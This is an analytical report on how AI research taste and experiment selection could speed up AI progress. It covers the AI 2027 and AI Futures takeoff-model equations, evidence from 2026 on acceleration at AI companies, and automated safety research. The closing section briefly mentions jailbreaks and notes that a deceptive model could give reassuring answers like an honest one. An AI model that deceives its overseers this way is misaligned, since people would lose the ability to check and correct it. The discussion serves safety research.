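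Even the fivefold gain comes mostly from using the computers better. Because new code is always ready, the company can devote all its computing power to its most important project for a while, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Running smaller experiments would give another factor of 1.2 to 2, as would catching bugs and stopping hopeless runs early. These gains run out once compute becomes the bottleneck.

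The forecasters' next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researcher at everything, including taste, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. They estimate its effect in steps.

| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times as fast | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many of them | 3 |
| All of them are as good as the best | 2.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 |
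| Total | about 26 |

The 7 in the first row accounts for limited computing power. People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut their progress per hour to 22% of what it was, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. The estimate is based on an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers typically thought that losing 90% of their computing power would leave them working at 60% of their speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because company research uses more computing power, and then extrapolated to a thirtyfold cut.

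Better researchers contribute only a factor of 2.5 to the total. Above human level, though, taste accounts for nearly all of the further speedup. The next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland take the best human's lead to be worth a factor of 3.25 in taste, so a lead twice as large is worth 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10. That raises the speedup from roughly 25 to 250, with no change in the speed or number of copies.

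The forecasters expect that research taste can improve beyond that of today's best researchers, because researchers differ so much in taste and the differences don't seem to shrink near the top. They suggest that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on one of them might have ten times the taste of today's best researcher, and that human brains are only a small part of the range of possible minds. They call this reasoning highly speculative.

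### Two figures from one survey

The 2.5 and 3.25 figures both come from a survey of eight friends of the forecasters who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The respondents estimated how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Their median estimate was 6.25 times as fast, and 3.25 times counting experiment selection alone.

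A real company already has a mix of good and excellent people, so replacing them all with copies of the best would gain less than a factor of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the present mix is halfway there on a multiplicative scale, which makes the gain the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. By the same rule, the gain from selection alone would be the square root of 3.25, or 1.8. Elsewhere in the forecast, they cite the full gap of about 6 when arguing that researchers matter as well as computing power.

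Both uses are legitimate. The 6.25 compares two imaginary companies. Forecasters need the smaller number to estimate what happens when AI systems replace a company's current staff. That number depends on a guess about how much the company already benefits from its best people.

### The December 2025 equations

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* replaces this chain of factors with equations. The versions here follow a summary that the researcher Thomas Kwa wrote in a comment after talking to two of the developers.

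The first equation gives experiment throughput, $X$:

$$X = \left(\alpha\,C^{\zeta\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,L^{\lambda\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$C$ is the computing power available for experiments and $L$ is the coding labour of people and AI systems, both relative to today. The exponents $\zeta$ and $\lambda$ represent diminishing returns. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.5, a hundred times as many programmers count as only ten times as much labour, because they get in each other's way. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much computing matters relative to labour, and $\rho$ sets how well one can replace the other. If $\rho$ were 0, enough labour could make up for any shortage of computing. The developers' median for $\rho$ is −0.155, so a fixed supply of computing eventually limits what more labour can achieve.

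They are very unsure where that limit is. Their 90% range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times today's pace. Using 20, roughly the geometric mean of those two figures, gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.63 and the following throughputs.

| Coding labour | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 30 times today's | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 2.9 |
| 1 million times | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | 20 |

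With the same values and the default $\zeta$ of 0.65, cutting computing power tenfold lowers throughput to 38% of today's, close to the 40% in AI 2027.

The second equation multiplies throughput by taste, $T$, to give research effort, $R$:

$$R = T \times X$$

The model sets taste at 1 for the median researcher. Doubling taste doubles research effort, however scarce computing power is. A company with the values above would need about 60 times as much labour to double research effort through coding alone, which is why taste matters so much in the model.

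The third equation turns effort into better software:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} R$$

$S$ is software efficiency, or how much a company gets out of a given amount of training compute. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The median value for Eli Lifland, one of the developers, is 0.315, which means the company needs 24% more research effort after each doubling of $S$ to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

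Finally, multiplying $S$ by training compute gives effective compute, the model's main measure of AI capability. As effective compute rises, AI systems can take over more of the coding and their taste improves. This raises $L$ and $T$ in the first two equations, creating a feedback loop.

### How taste grows above the human range

The developers assume that taste follows a bell curve on a multiplicative scale. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each standard deviation is therefore worth a factor of

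$$3.7^{1/3.1} \approx 1.5$$

In the model, an AI system's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor of 1.5, whether the AI is below the median researcher or far above the best one. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would therefore have about $3.7^{9/3}$, or 50, times the median researcher's taste. (Dividing by 3.1 instead of 3 gives 45.) The model's superintelligent researcher would be roughly at this level, since its lead over the best human is again twice the best human's lead over the median. It would have about 14 times the best human's taste.

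Kwa objected that he had no idea whether somebody nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good. Nobody can check this directly, because on a bell curve only one person in about ten billion billion is that far above the median, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

The developers replied that the full model caps taste, so the gain per standard deviation shrinks at high levels, and that they meant the constant factor only as a good approximation around the human range. They cited a survey with 12 responses, which they advised taking with a "huge grain of salt". It suggests that the gain per standard deviation is about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two was 1.01 for a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a population of 100.

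That supports the curve up to about three standard deviations, but the next six are extrapolation. The headroom in AI 2027, at least 1,000-fold over the best humans, would take another 16 standard deviations at a factor of 1.5 each. Accepting it therefore requires much more confidence in the curve, or some other reason to think that AI systems could judge ideas in ways that people can't.

Kwa also questioned how the model treats a mixed team. The model averages the taste of all the researchers. When the best researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median, that average is only 1.09 times the median, so replacing everyone with copies of the best researcher would raise taste 3.4-fold. Under the halfway rule in AI 2027, the gain would be the square root of 3.7, or 1.9. Kwa pointed out that the best researchers set the direction for everyone else, so a company probably benefits more from their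 taste than an average implies. If so, it would gain less from replacing the rest, and 1.9 is the better figure. The developers agreed that another way of combining taste would be better but said they had run out of time to add it.

### When taste alone is enough for a runaway

Better research taste leads to better software, which leads to AI systems with better taste. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down by itself depends on two exponents.

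Suppose computing power and coding no longer change, and taste grows in proportion to $S^m$, so that $m$ is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. Putting this into the third equation gives

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{m-\beta}$$

The left side is the percentage growth rate of software. If $m$ is greater than $\beta$, growth speeds up as software improves, because taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. If $m$ is less than $\beta$, each doubling of software takes longer than the last. Each doubling of taste takes $2^{\beta/m-1}$ times as long as the one before.

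Lifland's median values were 0.248 for $m$ and 0.315 for $\beta$, so each doubling of taste would take about 1.2 times as long as the previous one, and improvements in taste alone would not keep accelerating. But $m$ exceeded $\beta$ in 38% of the simulations using Lifland's parameters, and 17% were at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 model, in which each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

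AI progress continues in the other simulations as companies keep buying chips and coding keeps improving. In the median simulation, going from full automation of coding to superintelligence took five years.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has studied the same question without treating taste separately. His measure, $r$, is the number of times AI research ability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his best guess for $r$ was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by early 2025. He also gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would produce three years of normal progress in one year.

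Kokotajlo and Lifland put $r$ at 4. They assumed that it would take ten years of research at the 2025 level to build an AI as good as the median researcher, and five more to match the best. Those five years add 50% to the total effort, or 0.58 doublings. They valued the improvement from median to best at about fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings, and 2.3 divided by 0.58 is 4. If the second stage took ten years instead of five, $r$ would be 2.3. Much of the difference from Davidson's estimate therefore comes from their guess about how long people would take to complete the second stage.

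The rest comes from how the two sides measure software progress. Davidson mostly looks at how much less computing a new method needs to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses new abilities, which the old methods might not have reached with any amount of computing. Davidson doubled his estimate to allow for these abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that too little.

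In the December 2025 model, the same quantity is $m/\beta$, or 0.79 with Lifland's medians. This isn't directly comparable to Davidson's estimate, which covers all research work rather than taste alone. It is far below the value of 4 from eight months earlier, mainly because the developers had since looked at how quickly AI systems moved through the human range on other skills and concluded that taste would improve more slowly.

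### Taste that goes out of date

In these equations, an AI's taste depends only on its effective compute. In another comment on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the researcher Oliver Sourbut argued that taste consists of rules of thumb about which experiments are worth running, rather than a general ability of this kind. In his view, researchers learn these rules by seeing how experiments turn out, and the rules become outdated as the field moves on to larger models and new kinds of data.

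Sourbut gave no equation, but a simple version of the idea treats taste as a stock, $K$:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gX - \delta K$$

Here $g$ is how much a researcher learns from each experiment, $X$ is experiment throughput as before, and $\delta$ is the share of the stock that goes out of date each year. The stock levels off at $gX/\delta$. If a company runs twice as many experiments but the field also moves twice as fast, $X$ and $\delta$ both double and taste stays the same. An AI that reads every textbook and interviews every expert starts with a large stock, but the stock still levels off at the same value.

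Runaway progress driven by research taste would be harder to sustain in this version, because faster progress reduces that taste. Sustaining the runaway would depend on AI systems learning much more from each experiment, which raises $g$.

Taste goes stale more slowly the better it carries over to new work. In the tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, experiment records from other projects helped a model almost three quarters as much as records from the same project, which suggests that taste carries over quite well. But the projects were all about current language models, and nobody has tested whether the same knowledge would still help after several years' worth of rapid change. AI systems may also learn from more experience than any person can. Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that lessons from all the deployed copies of an AI could make up for learning slowly from each one.

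### Slow steps and scarce chips

Critics of AI 2027 argued from Amdahl's law that the tasks AI can't speed up will limit the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that good taste reduces the number of times anybody has to do those tasks. An AI that programs no faster than people but picks experiments that are five times as valuable would still make about five times the progress.

This is right for work that comes with every experiment, such as coding it and waiting for it to finish, but not for work that comes with every new model. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrected an omission of this kind in August 2026 by adding the time a company needs to train a new model with a software improvement. In the earlier version, software improvements took effect at once. The correction made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower.

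The more serious objection concerns computing power. One version comes from the research group Epoch AI, which has a competing model called GATE. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarize it, $r$ is probably near or below 1 once a forecaster accounts for the need for experiments and data. Even if $r$ started above 1, it would soon fall, and software efficiency would increase less than tenfold before progress slowed.

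No company has ever had a thousand times as many good researchers as it could supply with chips, so it is hard to observe whether plentiful labour can replace scarce computing. Forecasters have mostly asked researchers to imagine it. In an informal Twitter poll with 185 responses, the typical answer was that ten times as much computing would make a researcher's work 1.2 to 2 times as fast. In the smaller poll of AI safety researchers, the median answer was 1.18. If people gain so little from extra computing, it can't be the only thing holding them back. But the respondents were thinking about their own projects, and most don't train the largest models.

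*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked its own staff what they would give up to use the company's best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people. If those two losses are equally bad, a 1% cut in computing hurts about 1.4 times as much as a 1% cut in staff. This ratio describes small changes to a normal team, but the forecasts depend on what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and computing stays fixed. In the equation for throughput, that much labour gives a gain of 1.3 at the low end of the developers' range and 5.5 at the high end.

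In Forethought's interviews, the five researchers imagined having 900 times as much labour, with no change in anyone's research taste. They estimated that AI progress overall would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast as it is now. The geometric mean of their estimates was about 5.

When the same people estimated the separate gains, such as those from debugging experiments before running them or making them smaller, their estimates multiplied to about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same trouble with their own list of gains from an AI as good as the best researcher. Those factors multiplied to 417, which they thought was too high, so they chose 25 instead. Separate gains overlap, because catching a bug early and stopping a run early may save the same hours of computing. Multiplying them can therefore greatly overstate the total speedup, even when each factor is modest.

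Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, without faster growth in training compute. He thinks this counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without extra chips. He still finds it plausible that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. Tadepalli is more sceptical because METR didn't rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments, and a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more of it.

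The model may also exaggerate the bottleneck. Kwa suggested that a superhuman researcher could learn to get the same answer from a smaller experiment. Lifland added that companies with abundant labour would move toward research that needs less computing, a shift the equations leave out.

### The parameters in 2026

In August 2026, Lifland and a colleague, Brendan Halstead, revised their parameter values based partly on an unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 was about level with human experts. The evaluation was probably an early version of TasteVal. Kokotajlo kept his values, which were already at or above Lifland's new ones.

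The table's first column of numbers gives a top researcher's taste relative to the median researcher's. The second gives how many standard deviations AI taste gains in a year of progress at the 2025 pace. The last two columns follow from the formulas above, with all other parameters at Lifland's December 2025 medians and no ceiling on taste.

| Forecaster | Top researcher's taste | Deviations per year | Taste at nine deviations | Each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
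|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 3.7 | 2.1 | 45 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August | 4 | 2.3 | 56 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August | 4.35 | 2.69 | 71 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August | 4 | 3 | 56 | 11% shorter |

In the model, whether taste alone leads to a runaway depends on small differences between two estimated numbers. Nobody knows either number to within 20%, so forecasters can't use the model to tell whether a runaway would happen.

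TasteVal allows a rough check on the third column. The leading models' compute multiplier doubled about every three months, a 16-fold increase in a year. With a factor of 4 between the top researcher and the median, that increase equals about six standard deviations of research taste. If AI progress during 2026 averaged 1.5 to 2 times its 2025 pace, the gain was three to four standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, which is at or above Kokotajlo's value. But TasteVal mostly measures taste on problems with a clear score, where AI systems do best.

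The overall forecasts changed as well. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's parameters had put the probability of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

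In response, the forecasters kept their old ranges for the taste parameters and threw out the simulated futures that didn't match the observed speedup. In the median surviving simulation, AI systems had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026, and an AI that could replace the best human researchers arrived in February 2027. Extending the recent trend in taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027 instead. All the forecasters now think that such an AI will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

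Discarding simulations that have already failed is reasonable, but the remaining ones use values from the extreme end of ranges that the forecasters had mostly guessed. A simulation can match a 1.7-fold speedup because taste improves quickly, because coding does, or because computing is less of a bottleneck, and each cause implies a different forecast for the following year. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast dates moved later. Davidson, looking at the same evidence, was less convinced that progress would keep accelerating once AI fully automates AI research, and wrote that it "could still go either way".

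The forecast also depends on treating taste as a single skill. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the November model by splitting taste into judging which small-scale results will hold up in a large run and judging whether the thing being measured is what the researchers want. An AI can practise the first skill because the large run eventually shows whether its judgement was right, but the second is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations a year, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task arrives in June 2027, but if the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, it arrives in February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but slower progress on the second skill fits TasteVal, where hiding the scoring method seemed to hurt Opus 5.0.

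## A worked estimate for AI research

The forecasters' models cover everything that speeds up AI progress. A rougher estimate for experiment selection alone needs only three inputs: how much faster research goes when AI systems choose the experiments instead of experts, an adjustment for research without a clear score, and the share of the research cycle that better selection can shorten.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
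|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup over experts | 1.15 | 2.3 | 4.37 | Measured |
| Adjustment for open-ended research | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Low figure measured on four problems, the others judgment |
| Share of the research cycle | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Judgment |
| Project speedup | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 | Calculated |

In Amdahl's law, $A$ is the speedup multiplied by the adjustment, and $p$ is the share of the cycle. In the middle case, $A$ is 2.3 × 0.75, or about 1.7, so the project speedup is 1/(0.3 + 0.7/1.7), or 1.4. In the low case, $A$ is below 1, which would mean the AI system chooses worse experiments than the experts. The company would then keep its experts' choices, so the project speedup is 1.

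### Reasons for the inputs

The speedups over experts come from TasteVal, which gave people and AI systems the same AI research problems. The middle figure is Claude Opus 5.5's result, and the other two are the ends of its 95% interval. Jaffe and Sherburn count the computing a researcher uses in successive experiments, so the ratio converts fairly directly into time for a company with a fixed number of chips. Laboratory algorithms gave a similar range, from 1 to 4.

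The high figure is also worth taking seriously because TasteVal compares the AI with the best expert on each problem. AI 2027's halfway rule implies that a top researcher is 1.9 times as good as a company's present mix of staff. An AI 2.3 times as good as the best expert would then be about 4.4 times as good as the people whose choices it would replace.

The low adjustment of 0.5 comes from the four TasteVal problems on which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method. Hiding it cut an earlier model's multiplier roughly in half. METR's capability update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives some support for a deduction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't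 find any of the designs useful. The high case makes no deduction, on the assumption that open-ended research offers enough extra good ideas to make up for the missing score. The middle figure is halfway between the two.

The share of the cycle that better selection can shorten is the weakest input. Better selection reduces the time spent on coding, running and reading exploratory experiments, but it doesn't shorten the final training run or the safety tests before release. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) writes that outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. If a new model takes a year from the first experiments to release, a final run of three and a half months leaves about 70% of the year for everything else. The high case assumes that research on the next model continues during the final run, so little time is lost. The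 low case assumes that large confirmation runs take up much of the remaining time.

These three cases describe the AI systems of late 2026. One available figure for superhuman taste comes from the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which puts a superintelligent researcher's taste at about 14 times the best human's. With the high case's adjustment and share, that figure gives a project speedup of 6.1. Using the middle share of 0.7 instead lowers the speedup to 2.9.

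### Research effort that is already growing

A sixfold speedup shortens a ten-year AI research project by less than a factor of six, an effect most estimates leave out. AI companies add chips and staff every year, so most of the work in a long project happens near the end. If research effort grows by 65% a year, the last two years of a ten-year project contain 64% of the work. A team that works six times as fast from the start still begins with the smaller resources of the early years, and it finishes before the larger resources of year ten arrive.

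The correction takes a few lines. Let $n$ be the yearly growth rate of research effort, so that effort after $s$ years is $e^{ns}$ times today's. A project that would have taken $T$ years needs a total effort of

$$\int_0^T e^{ns}\,ds = \frac{e^{nT} - 1}{n}$$

With a $k$-fold gain, effort is $k$ times as large at every moment, and the project ends after $t$ years, when the total reaches the same amount:

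$$k\,\frac{e^{nt} - 1}{n} = \frac{e^{nT} - 1}{n}$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{1}{n}\ln\left(1 + \frac{e^{nT} - 1}{k}\right)$$

With $n = 0.5$ and $k = 6$, a ten-year project takes about 6.5 years and a one-year project takes about 0.2 years. The table applies the formula to the speedups above.

| Speedup ($k$) | One-year project | Three-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
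| 1.4 (middle case) | 0.76 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| 3.3 (high case) | 0.36 | 1.4 | 7.6 |
| 6 (superhuman taste) | 0.21 | 0.9 | 6.5 |

On very long projects, the saving approaches a fixed $\ln(k)/n$ years. For a sixfold gain, that is 3.6 years, whether the project would have taken 20 years or 50.

The value of 0.5 for $n$ is a judgment, but the forecasters' equation for experiment throughput gives about the same figure. ronbodkin, following the AI Futures Project, puts the growth of computing power at about 180% a year. With the parameter values used earlier for that equation, this raises throughput at a rate of about 0.42 a year. If coding labour grows by 50% a year, which is a guess, that adds another 0.08. Because $n$ is a continuous rate, a value of 0.5 means growth of 65% a year, and growth of 50% a year would be entered as 0.41. The rate should exclude any growth that comes from better selection,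 which the estimate would otherwise count twice.

The formula assumes a one-time gain that arrives on the first day and stays constant. A growing gain saves less at the start and more later. Suppose the speedup is 1 today and doubles every year. A one-year project then takes 0.78 years, much longer than with a constant sixfold gain, because the speedup is still small. A ten-year project takes 4.9 years, which is shorter than with the constant gain, and the saving no longer has a fixed limit. But by the end the speedup would be 30-fold. Selection alone couldn't provide that even if it shortened 90% of the cycle, because the other 10% would limit the speedup to tenfold.

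Taste has been growing quickly. If the best compute multiplier on TasteVal kept doubling every three months (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months), it would rise from 2.3 to 37 in another year, and the middle case's project speedup would rise from 1.4 to 3.1. The speedup couldn't rise much further, because a share of 0.7 limits it to 3.3. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' final scores showed no such acceleration and doubled only about every 15 months. Extrapolating the quality of the results therefore gives a forecast of much slower growth than extrapolating the compute multiplier.

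### Why the forecasters' figures are higher

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a 250-fold speedup from a superintelligent AI researcher. A factor of 25 comes mostly from speed and numbers, which an estimate of selection alone leaves out. The remaining factor of 10 comes from better taste. If selection can shorten 90% of the cycle, Amdahl's law reduces that factor to 5.3.

In the December 2025 model, a 14-fold gain in taste multiplies research effort by 14, with no separate allowance for time that selection can't save. The August 2026 correction for training time moved the forecasts partway toward the lower figure.

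The other large difference is that the forecasters' models include a feedback loop between taste and software. The estimate here treats one level of taste at a time and doesn't predict how soon AI systems will reach it. It therefore can't rule out very rapid progress, but it shows that better taste would produce such progress only in combination with faster coding, faster training and more computing power.

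### What happened in 2026

By the end of 2026, there was some evidence on how fast AI companies were moving. The most detailed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project took 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, which is about 0.7, and estimated a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI.

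The result depends on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from other companies gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

Critics have offered two other explanations for the acceleration. One is growth in experiment compute. After allowing for that growth, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. That would make the speedup due to AI less than 1.45.

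The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), he points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later, which could be because Anthropic adopted the same method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that an earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, but one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

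OpenAI's data look more dramatic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 of the company's models predicted unseen code before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

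The sevenfold figure is probably a poor guide to the pace of research, partly because it makes the earlier years look slower than they were. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error, although GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which prediction error does not capture.

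The commenter gw also argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, so two years of ordinary human research reached its models at once. If so, the improvement should be averaged over those two years as well as the nine months at the new rate. The error fell by 0.161 over the full 2.75 years, or 0.059 a year, which is 2.7 times the old rate instead of seven.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the sample of unseen code is small and that a change in how the models divide up text may have affected the comparison. Broader capability indices don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use long outputs.

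Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that better algorithms have contributed more than extra training compute to the company's recent gains in capability (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That makes experiment selection more important, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments. But "algorithms" here can include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the gain from data came from collecting more text, which needs little research taste.

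Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since the situation may have changed in the weeks between them, or AI may have made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

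### Better choices or more experiments

All of this evidence measures how good the models were. A company can get the same improvement by running more experiments or by choosing better ones, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better choices.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if faster software progress alone doubled the pace of capabilities progress, software progress must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing power for experiments. If this is multiplied by taste, as the AI Futures Project does, many combinations of labour, computing power and taste could explain a 2.5-fold increase.

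| Explanation | Taste | Labour | Experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labour only | 1 | 5.3 | 1 |
| More labour and more computing power | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Better choices only | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Better choices and more labour | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1 |

A capability index would rise equally fast in all four rows. The last row uses the middle estimate of 1.4 for selection, so METR's result is compatible with that estimate, but also with no gain from selection.

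Other evidence suggests that most of the speed-up came from more labour. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the typical respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Cotra says that by November staff were informally reporting about 12 times as much.

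The timing also counts against selection as the main cause. METR's period of faster progress began in October 2025. On TasteVal, GPT-5.2, released that December, had a multiplier of 0.28 relative to the best experts, and models reached parity around August 2026. Models that chose worse experiments than the best experts could still have helped weaker researchers, and Anthropic may have had better models internally. But for most of that year, replacing a top researcher's choices with a public model's would have slowed the work.

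To separate the causes, a company could publish how much compute it used for experiments each month and how much its software improved. If improvement per unit of compute rose, better experiment selection would be a plausible reason, but so would fewer bugs. In a stronger test, the company would randomly assign projects to have their experiments chosen by either AI or people, and give both groups the same coding agents and compute.

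Forecasters also predicted the total speedup poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The inputs marked as judgment above could easily be wrong by as much as his forecast was.

### Which input matters most

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values, where the project speedup is 1.4.

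| Input changed | Range | Project speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over experts | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Adjustment for open-ended research | 0.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Share of the research cycle | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

For the AI systems of late 2026, the speedup over experts matters most. Testing more research problems would narrow the estimated range for that speedup, and hiding the score on more of them would also narrow the range for the adjustment.

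For superhuman taste, the share of the cycle matters most. With 14 times the best human's taste and no deduction for open-ended research, increasing the share from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the project speedup from 1.9 to 6.1. With the share at 0.9, increasing taste from 14 to 1,000 times the best human's raises the speedup only from 6.1 to 9.9. A forecaster interested in superhuman taste would therefore learn more from a record of how an AI company spends the months between two models than from a better estimate of the limits of taste.

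On long projects, the growth rate of research effort, $n$, can affect the timeline more than the size of the gain from better experiment selection. When $n$ is 0.5, a sixfold gain shortens a ten-year project to 6.5 years. Doubling the gain to 12 shortens it to 5.2 years, while keeping the gain at sixfold and halving $n$ to 0.25 shortens it to 4.2. If $n$ is 1, a sixfold gain shortens the project only to 8.2 years.

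## What better selection could do for AI safety research

The estimate for AI research assumed that most experiments produce a number, such as a benchmark score. Some experiments in AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, do. For example, a developer who wants a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) can count how many succeed before and after a change. Other safety questions have no score. It is hard to measure whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model could give the same reassuring answers as an honest one, and nobody can run tests on a future system to see how it will fail.

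*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of task crisp and fuzzy, and argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in safety research than in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model, measure it and try again, but a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model will do something harmful once people rely on it can't safely give it the chance. Safety researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply.

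A closed loop needs a score to learn from, so the speedups measured in laboratories and on TasteVal apply directly only to scored questions. Scored and unscored questions therefore need separate estimates.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a scored safety question, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, one about eight times the size of the other, and asked them which of two chat replies was better. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method closes:

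$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{strong model's result} - \text{weak model's result}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{weak model's result}}$$

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the best possible result were 80%, a strong model that was right 70% of the time would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum.

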